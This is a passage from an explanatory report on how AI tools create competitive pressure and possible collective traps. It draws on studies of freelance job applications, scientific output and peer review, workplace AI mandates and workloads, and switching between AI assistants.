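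The letters' grades varied more than before, but employers paid less attention to the differences.

The number of applications per job more than doubled, but AI may have caused only part of this increase. The number of applicants rose by 46%, while the average applicant sent 23% more applications, so most of the growth came from new applicants. Some may have applied because AI made it easier, and others for unrelated reasons. LinkedIn separately reported a 45% rise in job applications over the year to 2025. Many observers blamed AI, but again without a comparison that could isolate its effect.

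Employers on Freelancer.com coped partly by ignoring more of the applications. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that around 60 applications may arrive within minutes and that it is hard to know which applicants are any good. The researchers inferred from clicks which applications an employer had considered, so the rise from 12 to 17 in the number considered is approximate. If it is right, employers read somewhat more applications, but the average application was less likely to be read.

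### Hiring without informative letters

These records can't show directly whether better workers lost jobs, because nobody can observe ability. Galdin and Silbert therefore used bids and letters from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and cost of doing a job. They then simulated a market in which letters carried no information and employers could choose only by price and factors such as reputation and country.

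In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because able workers tended to have higher costs for doing the job, so they couldn't easily compete on price. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for workers who were both very able and expensive. Able workers' reputations didn't help them much, because the characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

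Workers as a group ended up 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on letters. The applicants in the example above gained as a group because the pay was fixed, but here average pay fell by 5%. The time saved was worth little because the average letter had taken only about a minute and a half. Employers gained less than 1%, since lower pay made up for weaker workers.

If the simulation is right, this is a collective trap for the average worker. The simulation probably exaggerates, because it assumes that letters become worthless, while the measured value of a better letter fell by only about 42%. It also leaves out AI's other effects, including any on workers' productivity. The actual average winning bid fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but bids in general also fell, and workers may have had other reasons to ask for less.

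### Who gains from the better letters

Freelancer.com launched its AI letter-writing tool in April 2023, but only for members on certain paid plans. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares members who had access with members who didn't, before and after the launch. The full data include 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. The study measures tailoring by how much the important words in a letter overlap with those in the advertisement, a measure that is cruder than a language model's grade but harder to dispute.

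Letters from members with access became 0.16 standard deviations better tailored on average, and weaker writers improved the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a private conversation with the employer by about 5%, though Cui and colleagues warn that this result is fragile. Across the market, the link between tailoring and these conversations weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

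This loss also affected people who hadn't used the tool. For their letters, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a conversation with the employer weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of these people had probably used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't see who had used AI, and it seems they trusted everyone's letters less. Someone who wrote a careful letter without AI benefited less from the effort because other people used it. This is the negative externality that a trap requires, and Cui and colleagues measured it in real hiring decisions.

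Employers relied more on reputation instead, and its link with being contacted became 22% stronger after the launch. A good programmer with no reviews may have the most to lose, since a thoughtful letter used to be one of the few ways she could stand out. Employers who had hired on the website before also discounted the letters more than newcomers did, perhaps because they remembered what the letters used to look like.

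Yet over the five months after the launch, Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or what they paid. They also saw no large rise in applications, possibly because the website limits how many each member can send. These findings don't support the simulation's prediction of lower pay, at least in the short run. Its results on who gets hired could still hold, because the same number of jobs can go to different people.

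*Labor market signals* (2026) likewise finds that AI improves the letters of weaker applicants most, but not their chances of an interview, because the improvement is in standard passages that recruiters don't care much about. When recruiters learn that applicants are using AI, they place more value on good letters that people wrote themselves. That would reward writing without AI where recruiters can tell, but employers on Freelancer.com mostly couldn't.

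AI may also make hiring fairer. An employer who rejects an excellent programmer because her letter is in poor English is making a mistake, and a tool that fixes her English would help them both. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which software that corrected job seekers' spelling and grammar helped them find work without making their employers less satisfied. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can either increase or reduce the number of mistakes employers make. Much depends on whether the effort of writing used to separate good workers from bad ones or only good writers from bad ones. On Freelancer.com it seems to have separated good workers from bad ones, at least for the part of the letter that was about the job.

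### More papers from each scientist

Scientists compete for jobs and money too, and committees often count their papers. But a paper may also contain a discovery that other people can use, so a rise in the number of papers could benefit everyone even if it changes nobody's rank.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. They checked each abstract for word patterns typical of AI. They then compared how many papers scientists posted after their first abstract with these patterns to how many were posted by similar scientists whose abstracts had none.

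Output was 36% higher on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% higher on SSRN (mainly social science). The increase was largest for scientists who probably don't write in their first language. For those with Asian names at Asian institutions, it ranged from 43% to 89% across the three sites, compared with 24% to 46% for those with white names in English-speaking countries.

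The effort a biologist in Seoul puts into writing in English has nothing to do with the quality of her biology. If AI does some of that work, she gains time in absolute terms, and readers get a clearer paper. She also catches up with native speakers, who lose an advantage they did little to earn. This gain is positional, but few people would call it a waste.

Kusumegi and colleagues observed these increases but don't claim that AI caused them. A scientist who is having a busy year posts more papers, which gives the researchers more chances to detect AI use. Her apparent adoption of AI could then coincide with a burst of work that would have happened anyway. The data also stop in June 2024, and newer models can do far more of the research, so the effect today could be quite different.

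### What reviewers have to read

Reviewers used to be able to learn something from the prose as well. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with signs of AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the scores reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference in 2024.

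They take this as evidence that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But reviewers gave these papers lower scores, so the disguise can't have worked very well. Complexity may also just reflect how much of the text AI wrote, and scientists who leave most of the writing to AI may take less care over the rest of their work. Either way, AI prose is more likely to slow reviewers down than to fool them, since they can no longer use the writing as a quick first guide and have to read the paper closely to find out whether it is any good.

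That time is limited. The conference needed about 28,000 reports, almost four for each submission. If submissions rose by the 36% seen on arXiv, reviewers would have to write about 10,000 more. This is only an illustration, because Kusumegi and colleagues measured what scientists posted, not how many hours reviewers worked. Software that helps reviewers check papers might take on some of the extra work. If it doesn't, Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, much as the employers on Freelancer.com did. Being judged on where she works could then cancel what the biologist in Seoul gained from better English.

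In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth relays a comparison to a motorway where a tollbooth holds up traffic, so extra lanes don't help. If peer review is the tollbooth, writing papers faster mainly makes the queue longer.

Grant proposals resemble job applications more than papers do, because the funder's budget is fixed and a rejected proposal is usually of little use to anyone. Neither Kusumegi and colleagues nor the two studies of Freelancer.com covered grant proposals. Suppose a funder can pay for 10 projects, and 50 researchers each spend 20 days writing one proposal. If AI halves the writing time and they still send one each, they save 500 days in total. If they send two each, they save no time, each proposal's chance of success falls from 20% to 10%, and reviewers have twice as much to read. A researcher may still feel she has to send two because everyone else does.

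AI could save much more time on a grant proposal than on a letter that took a minute and a half, so researchers could be clearly better off if the number of proposals stayed the same. Funders might also make worse choices, as the employer in the earlier example did, if they used to be able to recognize careful planning from the writing. Both effects need measuring before anyone can say whether AI has trapped grant applicants.

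### Larger careers and narrower topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, links AI use to gains for individual scientists but a narrower range of research overall. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify the papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other.

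This is evidence about scientists who analyse data with AI, and most of it has little to do with chatbots. The papers go back to 1980, and the most common methods were older forms of machine learning, such as programs that learn to sort images. Hao and colleagues call their results for the recent period preliminary.

Some of the individual gains look positional. Papers that used AI received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, but if all papers used AI, they couldn't all get twice as many unless reference lists became twice as long. Scientists who take up AI may also have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

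It is also unclear who would lose. Teams behind AI papers averaged about two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other papers. If AI replaces some of the work juniors used to do, those who get a place on a team may advance faster, while others may never get one.

The narrower range of topics is weaker evidence of a collective loss than the paper's title suggests. Papers that use microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range than papers that don't. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrowness can't have shrunk the range of science as a whole by anything like 4.63%. That range would shrink only if researchers gave up other topics to work on those that suit AI, which tend to have plenty of data. The rewards that Hao and colleagues found give researchers a reason to switch, but comparing AI papers with other papers can't show how many have done so.

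Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found signs that scientists who use AI read more broadly. After their first paper with signs of AI use, scientists were about 12% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was somewhat newer and no more famous than before. Both results can be right, since a scientist may use a chatbot to find unfamiliar reading and still choose a research question because a large dataset exists for it. If AI caused the broader reading, it is a gain that other scientists' use of AI doesn't reduce.

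## Pressure to use AI at work, and where the saved time goes

Freelancers and scientists mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI, but employees often have a boss who wants them to. Employees may also have less control over the time AI saves them. If a chatbot saves a worker an hour, she benefits only if she can go home earlier, earn more, or spend the hour on something she prefers. So far, most of the saved time seems to go into more work. That could still be good overall, depending on what the extra work is worth and who benefits.

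### Employers who insist and colleagues who go first

Some employers leave their staff little choice about using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Shopify, an e-commerce company, made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it.

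Coinbase's mandate gives an engineer a reason to use AI even if none of her colleagues do, so a mandate alone doesn't make a collective trap. It may be part of one if the company issued it to keep up with competitors. Performance reviews are more likely to set colleagues against each other, because they often compare people. If a review counts AI use itself, workers may also use AI just for show. LeadDev, a trade publication for software managers, warns that adoption becomes "impression management" once companies turn it into a metric.

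Encouragement is a milder kind of pressure. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbot use but provided no tools or training, the figures were 76% and 18%. Encouragement probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because workers who are keen on chatbots may also be more likely to work for employers who encourage them. Even if it does, more than half of the workers who used chatbots after being encouraged would have used them anyway.

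Colleagues also seem to influence whether people adopt AI at work. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers AI agents that write and edit code in response to typed commands. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that an engineer's odds of trying one were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people they exchanged code reviews with had recently used it. LeadDev gives a figure of 216% for colleagues who shared the same boss's boss. These are increases in odds, which are larger than the corresponding increases in probability. If 10% of engineers with no such colleagues tried the tool, the two figures would mean that about 15% and 26% of engineers with such colleagues did.

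Engineers may have felt pressure to keep up, but they may also have seen the tool work well for somebody else, which is social learning. Close colleagues also do similar work, so a tool that suits one of them will often suit the rest. Henley points out on his programming blog that managers' use had an even bigger effect than code reviewers' use, but some of that effect could come from the company telling people to use the tool.

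### What young workers say and what they hide

*How Gen Z Uses Gen AI—and Why It Worries Them* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 survey led by researchers at the Wharton business school, with Gallup. Of the nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28 surveyed, 79% believed that AI makes people lazier and 62% worried that it makes people less smart, yet 74% had used an AI tool in the past month.

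Rogelberg (2026) changed "people" to "colleagues" in the headline of a Fortune article, *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, and added that young workers may see AI as key to their own promotion. The article bases the claim about promotion on speculation, not a survey answer. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the research, suggests that young people value immediate rewards over distant ones, and that many may think AI makes other people lazy but not them. Neither explanation involves competition with colleagues. Someone who uses AI because it is tempting could benefit from stopping even if others continued, so she isn't in a collective trap.

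In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 48% of employed members of Generation Z thought that AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 15% thought the opposite. But the question was about the workforce as a whole, so a worker who saves an hour a day with AI could still worry about other people's jobs, or about her own in ten years.

None of these answers measures fear of falling behind. The Fizz survey came closer because it included a question about pressure from the job market, but it covered only students who chose to answer.

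Distrust of AI-assisted work works against the pressure to use AI. In Gallup's survey, 69% of young workers said they would trust work more if it was done without AI, and 28% said they would trust it more if it was done with AI's help. Like the willingness to punish chatbot users described earlier, this distrust gives workers a reason to avoid AI or hide their use of it.

About one in six people in the Wharton-led survey said they used AI at work even when told not to, according to Rogelberg. Their employers were not pressing them to use it. The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI* quotes the researchers as saying that what matters now is whether young employees "will hide it from their employers".

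Hiding AI use can let a worker keep the time she saves. If she secretly uses AI to finish an hour's report in ten minutes, her boss still thinks it takes an hour and has no reason to ask for six reports in that time. But colleagues who don't know she uses AI see someone who works very fast, and they may feel pressure to match her.

### A company that asked for twice as much

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review and that then become part of the product. He and colleagues studied the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

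| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Days per month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

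AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use seen in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also produced more new features and bug fixes, and didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes. This is good evidence that they did more work, though He and colleagues stress that it doesn't show what the extra code was worth.

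The developers don't appear to have gained free time. If anything, they worked about a day more each month, although that increase may partly reflect the extra activity recorded when someone submits more code. The employer got more code per developer, and customers may have got better software. Some of the value went to the AI supplier, because spending on one coding tool reached $856 per developer per month. The records don't include pay or sales, so they can't show how the company and its customers divided the rest.

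A developer who submitted 21 pull requests a month would have been average before the mandate, but at the same pace she would have produced less than half the average by April 2026. If her manager compared her with the other developers, she would rank lower even though her output hadn't changed, as in the small model.

Yet the mandate itself seems to have had little effect. Setting aside the gains from adopting AI, output across the company rose by only about 10% after the mandate date. Most of the overall gain came as developers got more practice with the tools.

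### When the benefit goes to customers

Extra code also doesn't always reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The full range of AI tools raised saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. People still have to review and release what AI writes. If writing code is half the work of a release and AI reduces it to nothing, a team can still release at most twice as often.

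The number of new apps on four large marketplaces had grown, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A smaller share of new apps reached even a modest audience. This resembles the job applications, because more apps are competing for the same attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or whether people just haven't found them yet. Their data also leave out most business software, including the kind the company with the mandate sells, so its customers may have gained more than app users.

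Suppose customers do gain. An accountant prepares ten tax returns a week for $200 each. With AI she can prepare fifteen, but so can every other accountant, and competition pushes the price down to $140. She now earns $2,100 instead of $2,000, but the extra strain is as bad for her as losing $300. That leaves her with the equivalent of $1,800, which is $200 less than before AI. If she alone gave up AI, she would earn $1,400. The accountants are in a collective trap, because AI has an individual value of $400 and a collective value of −$200 for each of them.

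But her ten original clients save a total of $600 a week, and five more people can now afford an accountant. Society is better off, even though AI has made every accountant's working life worse. A ban on AI in accounting would give her back $200 a week but cost her clients at least $600 a week.

She is also a customer, so if AI lowers the prices of the other things she buys by more than $200 a week, she gains from AI overall and loses only from its use in accounting. Asking her about her own job wouldn't reveal this gain. But nobody gains if accountants use the saved time to write longer reports that their clients don't read.

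### Hours and pay

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, find signs that customers and employers take much of the gain. They used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans recorded how they spent a day. After ChatGPT came out, weekly working hours in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure rose by about 3.75 relative to hours in occupations at the 25th percentile. The increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power, and where competition forced companies to pass their gains on to customers. Hourly pay was also higher in the more exposed jobs, so workers may have received something for the longer hours.

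Nearly four hours is a large increase to attribute to a product that was only a year old when the data ended. Jiang and colleagues measured how closely AI patents matched the tasks in each occupation, not whether anyone used AI. Part of the increase might come from changes in office routines after the pandemic, since many exposed jobs are office jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that AI's positive effects on American hours and wage growth became much weaker after language models arrived.

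The Danish records are more convincing because Humlum and Vestergaard linked them to what each worker said about using chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's release, pay and recorded hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, and even daily users showed no effect.

Most users (85%) said they spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. If users had taken all that time off, the records would probably show it. So most of the gain seems to have gone to employers or their customers, if the other tasks were useful. Workers may still have benefited by swapping a boring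 task for a better one, and users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to report greater job satisfaction.

Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the few who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Some of this gain may have come from getting jobs that others would otherwise have had.

As in the learning trials, comparing users with non-users misses anything that affects both, such as a whole office coming to expect faster work. AI did create extra work for 4% of people who had never used it. Among teachers who had never used it, the share was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. That is an externality, but it comes from students rather than other teachers.

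### Fuller days, and work passed to others

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes how expectations can rise without an order from management. The researchers observed an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025 and interviewed more than 40 of them. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Designers and product managers began writing code. People sent prompts during lunch, or just before leaving so that the AI could work while they were away.

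A faster pace came to seem normal as everyone saw how much others were doing, and many felt more pressure than before they used AI. "You just work the same amount or even more," one engineer said.

This looks much like a rat race, in which each person's speed raises what others expect. The employer got more work done, and the workers gained new abilities but rested less. But they often took on the extra tasks because they enjoyed them. Ranganathan and Ye also had no similar company without AI for comparison. Their warnings about burnout are plausible, but a study of one company can't show how common burnout is.

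Some of the work also falls directly on colleagues, who have to check code that someone else gets credit for submitting. Engineers at this company had to correct and finish code that others had produced with AI. At the company with the mandate, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

People who use AI may also turn to each other less. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) links using language models for work tasks to a weaker intention to ask colleagues for help, though this was protected against when people used the models in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. Experienced workers may welcome fewer interruptions, but newcomers, including those who never use AI, might lose out if colleagues stop helping each other.

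### The case that workers benefit

Some workers keep part of the time they save. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarizes a trial in 66 firms with 7,137 workers. Those who received and used Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email and office software, spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no clear change in how many tasks these workers completed. The firms chose at random who got access, so this is stronger evidence than interviews at a single company.

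However, very few of their colleagues had Copilot, according to the website State of AI. A manager has little reason to expect more from a whole department when only a few people have a new tool. The researchers did compare workers who had more colleagues with Copilot to those who had fewer, and found "few substantive differences". That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens once everyone has Copilot.

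Many workers, including in Denmark, use AI without any push from their employer, and some use it against orders. They presumably get something out of it, even if part of that is keeping up with colleagues. The output gains look real, at least in software, and the benefits to workers could take longer to appear. Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbots to early computers, whose benefits showed up in economic statistics only after firms had built new routines around them. Workers might later get their share as higher pay or shorter hours, particularly if they or their unions can bargain for it.

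That hope is reasonable, but two years without an effect on pay is equally consistent with employers and customers continuing to keep nearly all the gains.

### Varying what colleagues use

To find out whether workers are trapped, researchers would need to randomly vary how many of a worker's colleagues use AI. *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (HCL Review, 2026) describes a trial that provides some of the evidence needed. Among 316 employees in 42 teams, AI that drew on the company's own knowledge raised productivity and satisfaction, and made employees more central to the network through which colleagues share knowledge. Higher satisfaction could be an absolute gain, but not everyone can become the person colleagues consult most. The average effect of having the tool also doesn't show how someone fares when her colleagues have it and she doesn't.

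A better experiment would randomly assign similar offices to give an AI tool to nobody, to a randomly chosen half of the staff, or to everyone. In offices where half the staff have the tool, comparing workers with and without it would measure its value to an individual. Comparing the workers without it in those offices with workers in offices where nobody has it would show how much other people's use harms them. Comparing offices where everyone has the tool with offices where nobody does would measure its collective value. Workers would be in a trap if the individual value were positive and the collective value negative.

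The experiment should last at least a year, and managers should be free to change targets and staffing, since higher expectations are the suspected cause of the harm. Researchers would have to record work done at home as well as official hours, and ask workers whether they would vote to keep the tool. They could use prices and sales to check whether customers benefited. Most office workers can already use a free chatbot, so the experiment would probably have to use a new and much more capable agent. A company like Microsoft could run the experiment with its next release by giving the agent to whole teams in random order.

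## Whether AI assistants have the network effects that hold people on social media

An employee who wants to keep up with her colleagues doesn't need the same chatbot as them. If they use ChatGPT, she can use Claude or Gemini and finish her reports just as fast. But a student who wants to keep up with friends who use Instagram has to use it too, because that's where they are. People can also stop using a chatbot without losing a friend, or switch to a rival the same day. This is a good reason to think that no one company has much hold over its users, but a much weaker reason to think that people are free to do without AI.

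### What other users add to an assistant

A product has a direct network effect if people use it to reach each other, as on Instagram. It has an indirect network effect if having many users attracts other companies to build add-ons for it. It can also have a data effect, in which the company learns from its users how to improve the product for everyone.

Assistants have had only weak direct network effects so far. Since November 2025, ChatGPT has offered group chats in which several people talk to each other and the chatbot. Someone who stays out of one may miss her friends' holiday plans, but her friends can just as easily plan on WhatsApp and have one person ask a chatbot about hotels. OpenAI's Sora app and Meta's Vibes, both launched in September 2025, looked much more like TikTok, with feeds of AI-generated videos.

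Indirect network effects have also disappointed the companies that hoped for them. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, call OpenAI's store for customized chatbots unsuccessful and say that Claude's plugins are too thin to make it hard for users to leave. AI may even weaken such effects in general. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to reproduce much of an established platform's app catalogue, so a newcomer will need less time to catch up.

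The evidence on data effects is more mixed. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, argues in *AI agents* that large integrated companies hold usage data that rivals can't reasonably replicate. But Narayanan and Kapur argue that the hoped-for cycle, in which business customers' data improves the model and attracts more customers, hasn't started, because businesses are reluctant to share their data. Users also don't seem to think the biggest assistant is the best. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found no significant difference in satisfaction between ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, although ChatGPT had far more users.

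Even strong indirect or data network effects wouldn't be enough to create a collective trap, because better add-ons or a better model don't harm someone who has no assistant.

### Memory, files and habits

Switching costs are what a person loses by changing products, and they would exist even if no one else used the product. Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about her job and family has to start again with a new assistant. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that the memories assistants store about users will help the leading companies keep their customers, and that leaving will be hardest when the memories are personal. It also predicts that a right to move that data to another assistant would weaken this effect.

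Companies have made switching assistants easier, since each wants its rivals' customers. In March 2026, Gemini began letting people import their memories from other assistants (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026). Users ask their old assistant to summarize what it knows about them and paste the answer into Gemini. They can also upload their old conversations, although Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* warns that getting them may take up to a day. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises to import what matters in under a minute. In Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026), a journalist who tried leaving ChatGPT called it a 15-minute job.

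At launch, though, Google's tools excluded business accounts, users under 18, and everyone in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. They didn't help many of the teenagers and office workers who face the most pressure to use AI.

Memories may also be less useful after a move. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested passing an agent's stored memory to a different model. In one setup, memory search had a miss rate of 40%, and keeping the full history made the damage repairable in only one direction of the move. Other ways of storing memory worked much better, so companies could largely solve this problem if they wanted to.

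Habits and attachment are harder to move to another assistant. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025, users protested until the company brought it back. They could not have bought the same personality from a rival. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. They attribute the difference to habit, but the two groups may also have wanted different things from a chatbot.

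Narayanan and Kapur also expect people who rely on AI to lose some of their skill at working without it. That loss would make it harder to give up AI altogether, but not harder to switch suppliers.

Yet a person can face all of these difficulties without being in a collective trap. Like the smoker described earlier, someone who has forgotten how to write a report without AI doesn't need her colleagues to quit with her.

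### What falling market shares show

Estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, reported by Shivam in *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, suggest that AI assistants don't hold their users as firmly as social networks do. If they did, we would expect the first big assistant to be hard to dislodge, but ChatGPT's share of the global market fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. Claude grew from 60 million monthly users to 245 million in the last five months of that period.

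But ChatGPT's share can fall without anyone leaving it. The published shares match a calculation that divides each assistant's users by the sum of all the assistants' users, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%, even though all 100 still use it. In the five months when Claude quadrupled, ChatGPT gained about 60 million users.

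Counting users also gives equal weight to someone who opens Gemini once a month and someone who uses ChatGPT all day. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of visits to six chatbots in September 2026. ChatGPT still seems to be most people's main assistant, and the others are often secondary.

Surveys also suggest that many people use more than one assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Awan and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents used at least two, but they recruited largely through Reddit and other technology communities. The share is lower in phone data. Kantrowitz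 (2026), in *New Data*, reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps in use at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier.

People who use two products may still find it hard to give up either. Many people use both Instagram and TikTok and would miss something if they left one. But one AI assistant can usually do another's job. The main limit on choice may be the number of good suppliers, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026).

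### Traps that need no network

All of this concerns people who switch from one assistant to another. For instance, Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that more people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Those who moved to Claude were still using an AI assistant.

In the small model from earlier, A is the share of classmates who use any chatbot. If half the class moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, A doesn't change, and neither does the harm to a student who doesn't use a chatbot. Competition with classmates causes that harm without any network effect.

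Doping in sport creates pressure to join in without a network effect. A drug that makes a cyclist faster would work just as well if nobody else took it, and riders don't all need to take the same one. But each rival who dopes pushes a clean rider further down the results. Once everyone dopes, the finishing order may be much the same as before, and every rider has taken on a health risk.

Private tutoring is a closer comparison with AI, because a tutor can teach a child something. In South Korea, where most schoolchildren have had some private tutoring, a family that gives it up saves money and time, but its child may fall behind in the competition for university places. The families are in a trap if all of them use tutors and what the children learn isn't worth the money and time. This can happen even when families have many tutors to choose from.

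In this way, AI seems to have harmed some of the freelancers described earlier, including people who hadn't used the letter-writing tool. They didn't have to share an app with anyone to be harmed.

The two kinds of trap differ in what it would take to get out:

| | Network trap | Competitive trap |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar case | Instagram | Doping |
| What a person loses by quitting alone | Contact with friends, and news of what they are doing | Her place in the ranking |
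| Who has to quit together | The people she wants to be in touch with | Most of those competing for the same prize |
| Whether a better rival product helps | Yes, once her friends move too | Only if it gives her as good a chance of winning |

Ten friends can leave Instagram together and keep in touch by other means, even if a billion people stay, though they might still miss the videos. Acting as a group would not protect ten students who gave up chatbots, because they would all fall behind the rest of the class.

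In the small model's main example, students who quit using a chatbot together come out ahead only if they make up more than 60% of the class. Each student ends up at −2 when everyone uses a chatbot, and a student without one loses 5 times the share of the other students who have one. If 30% of the class quits, the quitters end up at −3.5, worse than if they had kept using it. Even if more than 60% quit, each quitter could gain 3 by going back. In the competition for university places or freelance work, the "class" may be a whole country or the whole world.

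In a competitive trap, a better product can also fail for a reason unrelated to which product a user's friends use. Suppose the chatbot in this example writes students' essays, and a rival product tutors them. The tutor is worth 1 to a student in absolute terms and another 1 in rank, because it improves her essays a little. If the whole class used it, the gains in rank would cancel out, and everyone would be 1 better off than without AI. But whatever her classmates do, each student gains 3 from the ghostwriter and only 2 from the tutor, so they all pick the ghostwriter and everyone ends up at −2.

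Tutors like Khanmigo may therefore not offer the escape from the rat race that Bursztyn and colleagues hoped for, at least while students get better marks by having AI write their essays.

### What would make assistants more like social media

Schools and employers could create something like a network effect by choosing one assistant for everyone. If a team keeps its plans and notes inside an assistant, a member who doesn't use it misses what her colleagues are doing, much like a student who isn't on Instagram. This has begun in some workplaces. In Zou's survey, 72% of people with a paid Copilot plan had it through work or school, compared with 21% of those with a paid ChatGPT plan.

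Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, is an agent designed to work more like a colleague than a tool. Narayanan and Kapur worry that such agents will absorb so much of a company's unwritten knowledge that each becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". This is a forecast, and companies know the danger. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes businesses that deal with several AI suppliers at once, probably to avoid depending on one. But having several suppliers protects the company more than its staff, because an employee can hardly opt out of an agent that her team works through.

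An assistant can also benefit from an existing network. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp, where people's friends already are. The European Commission has ordered interim measures to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing assistants, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. If rivals have access, people can choose another assistant without leaving WhatsApp.

Network effects could be stronger for AI agents that deal with one another. If most people had an agent book their restaurant tables and restaurants stopped answering the phone, someone without an agent would have trouble getting a table even when plenty were free. She would be worse off because other people use agents, even though she isn't competing with them for a table.

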